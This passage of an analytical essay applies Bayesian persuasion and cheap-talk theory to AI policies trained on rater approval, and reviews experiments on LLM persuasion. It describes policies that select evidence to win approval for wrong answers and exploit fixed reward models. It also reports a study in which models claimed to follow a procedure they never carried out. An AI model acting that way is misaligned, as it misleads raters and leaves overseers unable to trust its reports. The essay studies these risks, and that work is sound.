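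The policy can't get past these limits by showing passages one at a time and stopping as soon as the rater is convinced, provided she knows the stopping rule. The rule is then part of the signal structure, and the same limits apply to her posterior when the policy stops. For signals that arrive in sequence, Francetich and Kreps show that the chance of her giving the truth a probability below ε is at most ln(π)/ln(ε) under any stopping rule, where π is the probability she gave it at the start. For a wrong answer in the running example, π is 0.7, so the chance that she ends up more than 90 percent sure it is correct is at most about 15 percent. The odds formula gives a tighter bound of 4.8 percent.

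She also does no worse than if she had ignored the evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The rater could reject every answer whatever she reads. If she instead takes the better action after each message, she does at least as well after every message, and so overall. The result assumes that evidence is free, but reading passages takes time, which needs separate treatment.

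### Why she may gain nothing

The same reasoning does not settle whether the evidence makes her any better off. In the running example she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right with or without it, because approving a supported answer is only as good as rejecting it. Evidence helps her only if it sometimes makes another action strictly better than the one she would have taken without it.

This holds at any threshold if we measure the outcome by her own payoffs. The rater who gains 1 from approving a correct answer loses 3 from approving a wrong one, so her threshold is 0.75. The best policy for winning approval gets 40 approvals from her, 30 for correct answers and 10 for wrong ones. She gains 30 and loses 30, so she is just as well off as if she had rejected everything.

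Her accuracy does improve in this case, from 70 correct verdicts when she rejects everything to 90 (30 approvals and 60 rejections). At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy and payoff are the same, but above it they differ because a false approval lowers her payoff more than a false rejection does. A developer who cares only about the number of correct verdicts can therefore benefit from evidence that doesn't raise the rater's payoff.

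Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in sales, where the best choice of product information lets the firm take all of the customer's surplus. They also argue that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, this suggests the audience's rationality is limited. So if raters are trying to maximise accuracy but judge answers less accurately with an AI's passages than without them, that would be evidence against at least one of the model's assumptions. The raters might hold a wrong prior, misunderstand how the policy selects passages, or fail to apply Bayes' rule.

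### Trust removes the limit

Both limits loosen as the prior μ rises, and they disappear once μ reaches *t*. The rater then approves without any evidence, so the policy can show uninformative passages with every answer and win approval for all of them, which makes the false approval rate 100 percent.

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct and that the rater approves an answer when her confidence in it is at least 0.5. The policy gets 100 approvals if it reveals nothing and 80 if it reveals everything. It can show evidence that varies her confidence between 0.5 and 1 without losing approvals, but it would lose one each time it exposed a wrong answer. She is not deceived, since she correctly believes that 80 percent of the answers are correct. She still approves all 20 wrong answers because no passage gives her a reason to single them out.

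A better policy can therefore get more wrong answers approved. At a threshold of 0.5, the maximum number of wrong answers approved per 100 answers is 30 when the prior is 0.3, 45 when it is 0.45 and 50 when it is 0.5. The maximum falls as the prior rises further, because fewer answers are wrong, and it is 20 when the prior is 0.8. For any threshold, this number peaks when the prior equals the threshold.

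If the rater raises her approval threshold as her trust in the policy grows, the policy can again win approval for only some of its wrong answers. With 80 of 100 answers correct and a threshold of 0.9, it can win approval for at most about 9 of the 20 wrong ones. Whether she should raise the threshold depends on her payoffs. If approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one are equally bad for her, she does best to approve every answer from such a policy when the passages it shows her are uninformative.

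### A rater who overrates the policy

So far the rater's prior has matched the true share of correct answers. Suppose instead that 30 percent of answers are correct but she believes that 45 percent are, perhaps because she formed her opinion on easier questions. She still knows the signal structure and still applies Bayes' rule. (A rater who is wrong about the selection rule makes a different mistake, which needs its own treatment.)

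The false approval rate depends on the rater's prior, not on the true share of correct answers, because she updates from her prior. If her prior is 0.45, as in the table, the policy can show support for 81.8 percent of wrong answers, and she will think each supported answer has an even chance of being correct. If 30 of 100 answers are correct, she approves those 30 and about 57 wrong ones, so 34 percent of the answers she approves are correct.

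Only about 43 of her verdicts are right, compared with 70 if she had rejected everything unread. The guarantee that evidence does no harm fails here because it assumes that the probabilities she uses to value the evidence are the true ones. Judged by her own probabilities, she still hasn't lost anything.

The next table varies her prior while holding the share of correct answers at 30 percent and her threshold at 0.5. In each row, the policy selects passages to maximize approvals.

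| Rater's prior | Answers approved, of 100 | Wrong answers approved, of 70 | Right verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| 0.45 | 87.3 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| 0.5 or more | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The pessimistic rater in the first row does better than the well-informed one because her low prior forces the policy to withhold support from more wrong answers before she will approve anything. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, first circulated as *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), find the same asymmetry in a richer setting. Their sender and receiver care about two different aspects of a situation, and the receiver ignores the link between them. If he therefore overestimates how often both sides want the same action, he is easier to persuade and can end up worse off. If he underestimates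 it, he benefits at the sender's expense. In the rater's case, both sides want approval when the answer is correct, so overrating the policy is the harmful error.

Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* that if two people agree on the signal structure but start from different priors, we can calculate one person's posterior from the other's without knowing what the evidence was. With two states, their posterior odds always differ by the same factor as their prior odds. That factor is about 1.91 here, so when the rater reaches 0.5, someone with the correct prior would be at 0.34. She therefore behaves exactly like a rater with the correct prior and a threshold of 0.34, and the bound μ/*t* gives 0.3/0.34, or about 87 percent, as before.

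Informative evidence partly corrects the rater. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under certain ordering conditions, people expect more informative evidence to bring someone else's average estimate closer to their own prior estimate. An observer who knows that 30 percent of answers are correct would therefore expect informative evidence to move the rater's average belief from 0.45 towards 0.30. Full disclosure would move it all the way to 0.30, but the policy that wins the most approvals moves it only to about 0.44. Under that policy, she expects to see support with 90 answers in 100 and sees it with 87, so she has only a small discrepancy to learn from.

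A rater can also start with the right prior but update too little. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) models a receiver whose belief moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, and shows that with a yes-or-no action, she too acts like an unbiased receiver with a different threshold. Suppose the rater in the running example moves only halfway. She reaches 0.5 only when the correct posterior is 0.7, so the policy gets 43 approvals instead of 60, and she gets 87 verdicts right instead of 70. If she moves less than two sevenths of the way, even proof won't persuade her, so she rejects the 30 correct answers as well. Updating too little makes a rater easier to persuade only if her prior is above her threshold. With a prior of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, a rater who moves halfway keeps approving until the correct posterior falls below 0.2.

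### Graded ratings

On many rating forms, the rater gives a score instead of a verdict. The policy's incentive then depends on how the score rises with her belief. As before, the policy gains nothing by selecting evidence if the score equals her belief, and it reveals nothing if the score is the square root of her belief.

An S-shaped map lies between a straight line and a threshold. Suppose a rater with posterior *p* gives the score 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which rises slowly near 0, fastest at 0.5, and slowly again near 1. The steepest line from the origin to this curve touches it at *p* = 0.75. The policy therefore does best by leaving her posterior at either 0 or 0.75, which means supporting the 30 correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The table gives the average score under each map, with a prior of 0.3.

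| How the score depends on belief | Nothing revealed | Everything revealed | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30, however the policy selects |
| Square root | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55, by revealing nothing |
| S-shaped | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.34, with support for 10 wrong answers |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60, with support for 30 wrong answers |

Under the S-shaped score, the policy gains about 0.04 over full disclosure by selecting evidence, compared with 0.30 under the threshold. The S-shaped score also raises the prior at which the policy stops gaining from informative passages, from 0.5 to 0.75. A steeper S would bring both results closer to those for a threshold.

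Even when the rater gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the policy's expected payoff can be S-shaped. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that if the receiver has private information, the sender can't predict exactly which posterior will sway her. His expected payoff then rises gradually, as it did when the threshold was uncertain.

Suppose an answer can be partly right, so its quality is 0, ½ or 1, and the policy's reward depends only on the rater's mean estimate of that quality. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a graph of reward against this estimate still shows whether the policy can gain from persuasion, but the height of the graph's concave closure is only an upper limit on the reward. If the three levels are equally likely and the reward is the square of her estimate, the closure has height 0.5 at the prior. The policy does best by revealing everything, which earns 0.42 on average. It can't reach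 0.5 because it would have to leave her certain that every answer's quality is either 0 or 1, which is impossible when some answers are half right.

The neutrality of the straight-line score also depends on a correct prior. The policy has an incentive to hide the truth if the rater overestimates how often it is correct, and to reveal it if she underestimates this. Suppose again that 30 percent of answers are correct and that each is simply right or wrong. If the rater believes that 45 percent are correct, the policy earns 0.45 by revealing nothing and 0.30 by revealing everything, so it reveals nothing. If she believes that only 20 percent are correct, it earns 0.20 by revealing nothing and does best by revealing everything, which still earns 0.30.

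With three or more states, an overrated sender may do even better. Alonso and Câmara imagine a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it, and the benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. He therefore expects a benefit of 1.7 and she expects 1.1, so she estimates that full disclosure would lower his effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average.

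Yet the politician can gain from a study that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. The bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to about 1.83 if it isn't. She gives the second outcome a 90% probability, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. Alonso and Câmara prove that, for almost every pair of differing priors, a sender facing three or more states gains from some such study if the receiver's action equals his expectation and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. If the politician's probabilities are the true ones, the study makes the bureaucrat work harder, on average, for a project that he already overrated.

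### Judging several claims at once

A long answer makes many claims, and evidence for one may bear on others. Yachbes and Tardos model this with their string of *n* yes-or-no facts, each written as a bit that is 0 or 1. The AI sees the whole string and commits to a rule for sending messages. The human knows the rule and the prior, and guesses each bit. She wants to guess as many bits correctly as possible, while the AI wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. We can read each bit as a claim that is true or false, and a guess of 1 as approval.

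From the prior alone, she would guess the likelier value of each bit and get an expected number *R*₀ right, which is at least *n*/2. Several message rules may be equally good for the AI, and Yachbes and Tardos look at the one among them that serves her best. They prove that even under this rule her expected number of correct guesses, *R*max, satisfies

*R*max ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

*R*max is the midpoint between *R*₀, her score from the prior alone, and a perfect score of *n*. So the AI's messages remove at most half of the errors she would have made without them. Since *R*₀ is at least *n*/2, *R*max/*R*₀ is at most 3/2.

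If the rater guesses 1 more often than there are 1s in the string, at least one guess is wrong for each extra 1, so her expected score is at most *n* minus the expected excess. The rest of the proof must show that an AI acting optimally for itself produces a sizeable excess.

Yachbes and Tardos do this with a decoy. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and shows her both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so she can reasonably guess 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability *p*, she then guesses 1 for it with probability 2*p* − *p*². Honest reporting would give *p*, and no rule can give more than 2*p*, or 1 if that is smaller. The decoy always gets the AI at least halfway from *p* to that upper limit.

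Summed over all the bits, the distance between those two figures is *n* − *R*₀, the number of errors she would expect to make from the prior alone. The AI's best rule must serve the AI at least as well as the decoy does, so it produces an excess of at least half that number. Subtracting this from *n* gives the bound.

If the bits are independent, the rater gains nothing from the AI's evidence, and her expected score stays at *R*₀. The AI can treat each bit like a separate defendant in the prosecutor's example, since learning about one bit doesn't change her beliefs about the others. For every bit that is more likely 0 than 1, it leaves her either indifferent or certain of a 0. It gives her no evidence about the bits she would already guess to be 1.

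If the bits are only weakly dependent, the messages can add only a little to the rater's expected number of correct guesses. Suppose the probability of every string is at least 1 − η times what it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Then *R*max is at most *R*₀ + η*n*. With ten bits and η = 0.1, the messages can give her at most one more correct guess on average.

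Stronger dependence can help her more, as a six-bit example shows. Only six strings are possible:

| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| 010111 | 0.3 |
| 001000 | 0.2 |
| 111000 | 0.2 |
| 100110 | 0.1 |
| 100011 | 0.1 |
| 100101 | 0.1 |

Five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the third is 1 with probability 0.4. From the prior alone, she expects 3.1 correct guesses. Yachbes and Tardos construct a rule that is optimal for the AI and raises this to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. After one of its messages, she knows that the string is either 100101 or 100110, with equal probability. She then knows the first four bits and guesses 1 for the last two, so she gets five of the six right. Because the bits depend on one another, a message that leaves her uncertain about some of them settles others.

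The example proves that no ceiling as low as 5/4 can hold for every prior. The lowest ceiling that does hold is between 39/31 and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos don't determine its exact value. They also leave open what happens if the AI sees only part of the string, or if the human values each additional correct guess less than the last.

The rater can't count on the gain in the six-bit example. Under the best rule for the AI, she guesses 1 for five bits on average. But the AI could get the same five by saying nothing, since five of the bits are already at even odds and the model assumes she guesses 1 in a tie. She would then average 3.1 correct guesses, compared with 3.9 under the rule. An AI that cares only about approvals has no reason to prefer the rule over silence.

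## Is a policy trained on approval really such a sender?

In some ways the commitment assumption fits a trained policy better than a human persuader. Once training stops, the policy's weights are fixed, so it selects evidence by the same rule for every question, whereas a prosecutor might be tempted to bury a bad forensic result after seeing it. Training also evaluates the policy by its average score over many questions, just as the theory's sender evaluates a signal structure by its average payoff.

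But commitment in the theory also requires the rater's response to depend on the rule. In the running example, the policy stops at 30 supported wrong answers because one more would push the rater's posterior below 0.5, and the policy would lose all 60 approvals. In ordinary RLHF, the policy faces no such penalty, because the reward model gives the same message the same score however often the policy uses it.

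### What a fixed reward model rewards

Let *m* be a message, meaning an answer together with its passages, and let *R*(*x*, *m*) be the score the reward model gives it on question *x*. If the policy sends *m* with probability π(*m*|*x*), its expected score on that question is

Σₘ π(*m*|*x*) *R*(*x*, *m*).

Because *R* does not depend on π, the policy can maximise this sum separately for each question by always sending the highest-scoring message. A committed sender can't do this, because his payoff from a message depends on the posterior it produces, which depends on how often he sends the same kind of message in other cases.

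Suppose developers train a reward model on ratings from the earlier quotation example, where raters approve the 38 answers in 100 that have a quotation. The reward model learns to favour quotations. If the developers train the policy against this reward model, and a convincing quotation is available for every answer, the policy learns to attach one every time. It then gets 100 approvals from the reward model with 30 correct answers. The reward model scores all 100 like the original 38, of which 63 percent were correct, so the average belief implied by its scores is 0.63 when the true share is 0.30, which violates Bayes plausibility. A rater who knew about the change would go back to a belief of 0.30 and reject everything.

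Best-of-*n* sampling, WebGPT's more successful method, makes this choice explicitly for each question. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains the policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each message's starting probability by *e*^(score / penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a quotation raises the score by twice the penalty's weight. The odds of showing one then rise by a factor of about 7.4, which raises the quotation rate from 80 to 97 percent for correct answers and from 20 to 65 percent for wrong ones. About 74 answers in 100 now carry a quotation, and only 39 percent of those are correct. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, but not within the limit of 60 approvals that a committed sender would face.

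Developers can refit the reward model to fresh ratings, which restores some of the missing response, but the policy would still treat each new reward model as fixed. If the policy and the raters kept adjusting to each other until neither had a reason to change, they would reach an equilibrium of a game without commitment. The outcome of that game depends on whether the policy can forge its evidence.

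### Evidence that the policy can withhold but not forge

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can hide information but can't lie about it. Their argument, known as unravelling, implies that a sceptical buyer can get the seller to reveal everything, even if the seller has made no commitment.

Suppose the policy's search sorts 100 answers into five groups of 20, whose answers are correct with probability 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.30. For each answer, the policy can show the complete search result, which the rater can verify, or show nothing. The rater's score equals the probability she assigns to the answer being correct.

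If the policy always showed nothing, every answer would score 0.30, and the policy would gain by revealing the results for the 0.70 and 0.40 groups. The rater would then infer that an answer without a result belongs to one of the other three groups, whose average is 0.13. The policy would now gain by revealing the 0.25 group, which lowers the average of the remaining two to 0.075, so it would reveal the 0.10 group as well. Only the worst group would then be left without a result, so the rater could identify it.

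With an approval threshold of 0.5, unravelling stops earlier but protects the rater just as well. The policy reveals the 0.70 group and wins 20 approvals. The other 80 answers average 0.20, so she rejects them, and disclosing more about them would not change her decision. A committed policy with the same search results could win 48 approvals by mixing the 20 strongest answers with the 20 in the next group and 8 from the group after that, so that exactly half are correct.

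The argument needs several conditions that training on approval often fails to meet. First, the rater must know that the policy has a result to show. Suppose the search fails for a random half of the answers, and the policy can't prove that it failed. Silence can then mean either a failed search or a hidden result. In equilibrium the policy hides its results for the two worst groups, and the rater gives every silent answer a probability of about 0.24, so the worst answers score 0.24 instead of 0.05.

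The policy must also be able to show everything relevant. GopherCite's single quotation, even if genuine, can't prove that the rest of the document contains nothing against the answer. A rater who sees one passage because the screen has room for only one learns little from the absence of others. She also can't assume that omitted evidence is unfavorable if showing it would have a downside for the policy.

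Finally, the rater or reward model has to lower the score when evidence is missing. A rater with selection neglect won't, because she treats the passages she sees as a fair sample. A fixed reward model lowers the score only to the extent that past raters did. If it keeps giving 0.30 to answers with no result, the policy reveals the two best groups, hides the other three, and gets an average score of 0.40 instead of 0.30.

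### Evidence that the policy can invent

When a policy can freely make up a source or a quotation, the appropriate model is cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. In this model, sending a message doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff, nobody can verify the message, and it doesn't bind the sender. Messages can still be informative if the two sides' interests overlap enough.

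A policy that gains from approval of every answer has no such overlap of interests with the rater. If some message led her to approve, the policy would send it with all 100 answers. Her belief after seeing it would then be 0.30, and she would reject. The policy therefore gets no approvals.

Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid (2020) generalised this to any sender whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) compares their result with the one for commitment. Without commitment, a lower curve, the quasiconcave envelope, replaces the concave closure, and its height at the prior is the sender's best payoff. With two states, this height is the smaller of the highest payoff at any belief at or below the prior and the highest payoff at any belief at or above it. In the running example, these two payoffs are 0 and 1, so the envelope is 0 at the prior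 of 0.3, while the concave closure is 0.6.

Cheap talk can sometimes help such a sender. Suppose the policy scored 1 whenever the rater reached a confident verdict, with a belief below 0.1 or above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. A confident rejection would then score the same as a confident approval, so the policy could tell the truth about every answer and have no reason to lie.

*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) examines whether these results hold when the sender's payoff depends slightly on the truth. With two states, some equilibria disappear, but the quasiconcave envelope still gives the best payoff the sender can reliably obtain. A policy with a slight preference for having correct answers approved would therefore face much the same limit.

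Both sides lose when the rater doesn't believe the policy. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the receiver is certain to take the sender's favourite action. In the running example, the rater rejects everything, so the policy gets no approvals and the rater gets 70 verdicts right. Full honesty would give the policy 30 approvals and the rater 100 right verdicts, but the rater has no reason to believe a policy that claims to be honest.

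We can compare the models by asking how often the sources contain a convincing passage for a wrong answer. The table assumes that they always contain one for a correct answer. In the middle columns, the rater knows how the policy behaves, and each entry is the maximum number of approvals out of 100 that the policy can win.

| Wrong answers with a convincing passage available | With commitment | Without commitment | Fixed reward model that favours such passages |
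|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 40% | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 60% | 60 | 0 | 72 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, commitment makes no difference. The policy shows every convincing passage it can find, and the rater still has good reason to approve. When such passages exist for more than 3/7 of wrong answers, a committed policy withholds some of them. An uncommitted policy shows them all and loses the informed rater's trust, while a fixed reward model keeps approving. In the last row, genuine passages are no more useful to the informed rater than invented ones. How much the commitment assumption matters therefore depends on the sources as well as the training method.

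*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, in almost all cases commitment is valuable exactly when a committed sender benefits from randomising. The committed policy randomises, because it supports 3/7 of wrong answers and leaves the rest unsupported, even if all the wrong answers look alike. A policy that chooses the best-scoring message for each question would never leave an answer unsupported when support was available.

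### An intermediate case

Lin and Liu study a weaker kind of commitment in *Credible Persuasion* (2022). The sender can depart from his announced rule as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. Their model describes a large population of cases, in which outsiders can count the messages but can't see how the sender produced them. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes their game as one in which the receiver sees her own message and the overall distribution of messages before she acts.

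For a policy, this would mean that raters know how many answers come with support but not which kinds of answer get it. The committed solution still holds in the running example, because the policy gains nothing by moving support from correct answers to wrong ones. With support fixed at 60 answers in 100, it gets 60 approvals however it distributes that support.

The solution is fragile, though, because the policy also loses no reward by moving its support to other answers. If it supported 60 answers at random, the number of supported answers would be the same, but the rater's correct posterior would be only 0.30. The outcome therefore depends on small differences in reward. If approval of a wrong answer earned slightly more reward than approval of a correct one, perhaps because wrong answers tend to sound more confident, the policy would move support towards wrong answers and the solution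 would no longer hold. If correct answers were slightly easier to support, the policy would have a reason to put the support where the rater expects it.

This kind of commitment is easier to arrange than full commitment, because raters or developers could monitor the share of answers that come with support without knowing which answers are correct. A fixed reward model doesn't provide this commitment, since it scores one answer at a time and its scores don't depend on that share.

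### The policy also chooses the answer

In all of these models, chance decides whether an answer is correct, and the sender then chooses what to reveal about it. A real policy also writes the answer. If it can find good evidence more easily for correct answers than for wrong ones, seeking approval gives it a reason to answer correctly.

Suppose that for each question the policy considers one correct and one wrong answer. It can find a convincing passage for the correct answer with probability *p* and for the wrong answer with probability *q*, independently. If only one answer has a passage, it gives that answer. If both or neither do, it falls back on its old habits and answers correctly 30 percent of the time. Its share of correct answers is then

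*p*(1 − *q*) + 0.3(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, this is about 0.74, so accuracy more than doubles even though training included no check of whether an answer was true. With the two probabilities reversed, accuracy falls to about 0.14. In this example, accuracy improves as long as cases where only the wrong answer has a passage are less than 7/3 times as common as cases where only the correct answer has one.

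On a settled factual question, sources that state the correct answer should be much more common than sources that appear to support a particular wrong one. But for popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, sources that appear to support the wrong answer may be more common. The policy might also learn to make narrower claims that fit the passages it can find. These claims could be true but leave out what the user wanted to know.

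WebGPT gathers references before it writes, so it can fit its answer to the evidence more easily than GopherCite, which writes the answer first. But if a system generates several complete responses and chooses the best, the strength of the evidence can influence which answer the user gets, whether the answer or the evidence came first.

Better answers don't remove the persuasion problem. If the rater knows that accuracy has risen to 74 percent, her prior is above her threshold, and uninformative passages are enough for her to approve every answer, including the 26 in 100 that are wrong. A fair assessment of training on approval has to count both the wrong answers it avoids and those it helps to get approved.

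### The claim that RLHF produces persuasion-optimal text

Kwan Soo Shin argues in *The Compliance Gap* (May 2026) that RLHF produces a "persuasion-optimal signal" because raters reward text that makes them believe the model followed instructions.

In the main experiment, a user asked a model to check 50 files. The model could open them one at a time, as instructed, or use a tool that processed them in a batch. Six models each completed ten sessions under the plainest wording, and none followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Across the models, the text included a claim or promise of compliance at least 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions.

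Compliance varied with the task and the tools. Removing the batch tool raised it from 0 to about 75 percent on average, and a single correction during the session fixed all 30 cases where Shin tried it with the plain wording. Models recorded reasons for their decisions 97 percent of the time when asked to, but masked private data before analysing it only 4 percent of the time, even though that task had no batch tool. Shin attributes this difference to raters, who reward visible reasons but can't see the order in which a model handled the data. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure the rewards these models received in training.

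Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text and the user cares about behaviour. The proof shows that policies with equal rewards can differ in how well they serve the user. But this reward doesn't favour breaking a promise over keeping it, because both score the same. To conclude that models will break their promises, Shin also has to assume that they tend to take the easiest route, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the reward.

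The evidence for persuasion in particular is weak. None of the thirteen experiments compares a model before and after RLHF. In one pilot, two small models fine-tuned on examples of compliant behaviour chose the right tool more often but never completed the procedure. Shin takes this failure as a sign that RLHF was hindering them, but small models might also fail because the task is long.

The plain-wording results also don't fit Bayesian persuasion. If no session complies, a reader who knows this gives compliance a probability of 0, and no promise can raise it. A user who believes the promise has a mistaken view of the model, which is a serious problem but a different one from persuading a well-informed judge. A test of the theory would need to compare how often models claim compliance when they have complied and when they haven't, and then measure how readers' beliefs respond to those claims.

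Shin did test readers, asking nine people who saw only the text to classify 29 items as genuine, partial or false compliance. Their agreement was slight (kappa 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model had complied in 15 of the items, and the majority recognised none of them. Shin interprets this as the mark of a successful persuasion signal, but text that convinced readers of compliance would have led them to classify these 15 correctly. The raters seem to have been confused or suspicious, possibly because they had been told to look for false compliance.

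Shin rejects the alternative that the text is babbling, the economists' word for messages that carry no information. But cheap talk models predict uninformative text when interests conflict and nobody can verify the messages. Language models that judged the same items were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among three categories, so the text may carry a little information. The experiments give good reason to check logs of what a model did, but they don't show that RLHF taught it to persuade.

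### Do language models act like optimal senders?

Some experiments put language models in the sender's role. Cheng and You took 475 disputed claims from four collections of arguments and debates, and measured how far a sender could move another model's stance on a seven-point scale. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds, while GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts to check that the receiver's reactions were reasonable, and their judgements supported using that model as the receiver.

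Cheng and You trained their small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 examples while keeping the receiver's weights fixed. This is the same arrangement as training against a fixed reward model, since the receiver can't become more sceptical as the sender improves. The table shows average gains in points for one of the two training algorithms they used.

| Receiver | One message, before and after training | Three rounds, before and after training |
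|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01, 0.03 | 0.21, 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21, 1.45 | 1.34, 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.86 |

Training helped against all three receivers, so the sender learned more than how to exploit one model's weaknesses. The choice of receiver mattered much more than training. The untrained 3B sender moved Mistral by 1.21 points with one message, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

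Some of these gains are too large for Bayesian persuasion of a receiver with a correct prior. If each of the seven stances covers an equal range of belief, the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief is a staircase, and its concave closure is always less than one point above it. No selection of evidence could then raise such a receiver's average stance by a full point. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.27 and every gain against Mistral exceed this limit. Either the stances cover very unequal ranges or, more likely, the receivers give too much weight to one-sided arguments.

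Cheng and You do find some patterns that the theory predicts. Gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim than when it began with low confidence. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure. But they measured this variation by how similar the messages were in meaning, and a sender can vary its arguments without revealing more about the truth. They report gains in points and as a share of the scale, neither of which shows how close a sender came to the best it could have done.

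He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to avoid the need for advance commitment by having the persuader describe its own honesty within the message. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80 percent chance that he is lying. The buyer can then apply Bayes' rule to the seller's praise of the car. One version of the method spells out the calculation, and another puts the same reasoning into ordinary conversation.

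He and colleagues tested eight persuader models on 100 scenarios, with five models as listeners, and counted how often the listener accepted. When the persuader knew the listener's prior and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98 percent of the time with explicit calculations, 58 percent with a simple approach and 56 percent with one based on rhetoric. When it had to infer the prior and payoffs from the scenario, the conversational version did best, at 96 percent, compared with 84 percent for the simple approach. Listeners did take their payoffs into account, since tripling the loss from a bad decision in a separate test cut the explicit version's success rate from 96 to 31 percent.

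But nothing forces the persuader to keep to the honesty rate it announces. In the running example, a policy could declare that it supports 3/7 of wrong answers and then support all of them. A rater who believed the declaration would give each supported answer a 0.5 probability of being correct and approve it, although only 30 percent were correct. The announcement is cheap talk, so a rater who understood the policy's incentives would ignore it. High acceptance rates therefore suggest that the listeners trusted the persuader's description of itself.

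Another test by He and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the calculations with wrong ones, or with ones in the same format that were irrelevant to the decision. Listeners who had been told about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 percent of the time with correct calculations, 75 percent with irrelevant ones and 56 percent with wrong ones. For other listeners, the figures were 55, 47 and 26 percent. Errors clearly reduced acceptance, but irrelevant calculations worked almost as well as correct ones. He and colleagues conclude that an appearance of authority may account for more of the advantage than correct Bayesian reasoning.

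They also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers preferred the Bayesian versions 63 percent of the time, and some said the calculations gave a sense of authority even when they hadn't fully checked them. This measures which messages people find persuasive, but not how often the messages would change a decision, because the researchers had no decision to make.

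In *Information Design With Large Language Models*, language models do only part of the sender's job. The sender first chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, that sets the receiver's prior, and then chooses a signal structure to suit that prior. One model proposes slogans, another estimates what a customer would believe after reading each one, and a third checks that the slogan is accurate. An ordinary optimisation program then computes the best signal structure, and the system uses the result to improve the slogan. The case study applies this method to an invented outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious buyers. Because the optimisation program finds the best signals, the paper shows how someone could build a near-optimal sender around a language model, but not whether the model would behave like one by itself.

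Its theorems also show that a tiny change in the receiver's prior can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff if the optimal signal structure stays fixed. In the running example, a policy that supports 3/7 of wrong answers gets 60 approvals from a rater whose prior is 0.30. If her prior slips to 0.29, seeing support raises her belief that an answer is right only to 0.49, and she rejects all 100. A sender who adjusted his rule to the new prior would still get about 59 approvals. A deployed policy keeps the rule it learned in training, which makes it resemble a committed sender but also means it could lose every approval if raters came to trust it slightly less.

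## Can raters know how the evidence was selected?

To judge a set of passages correctly, a rater must compare how likely the current policy was to show them with a right answer to how likely it was to show them with a wrong one. Both probabilities depend on what else the policy found and how it chose what to show.

Raters are poorly placed to estimate these probabilities. A rater judges answers one at a time, but identifying a policy's habits requires many answers that someone has already checked for errors. She usually doesn't know which version of the policy produced an answer, and she doesn't see the passages that were left out.

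The policy also changes during training. In the earlier example with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a rater who had learned the old quotation rates would still give a quoted answer a 63 percent chance of being correct after the true chance had fallen to 39 percent. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what an AI did. They call it unrealistic to assume that such an evaluator knows the exact policy.

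### Twenty passages, three shown

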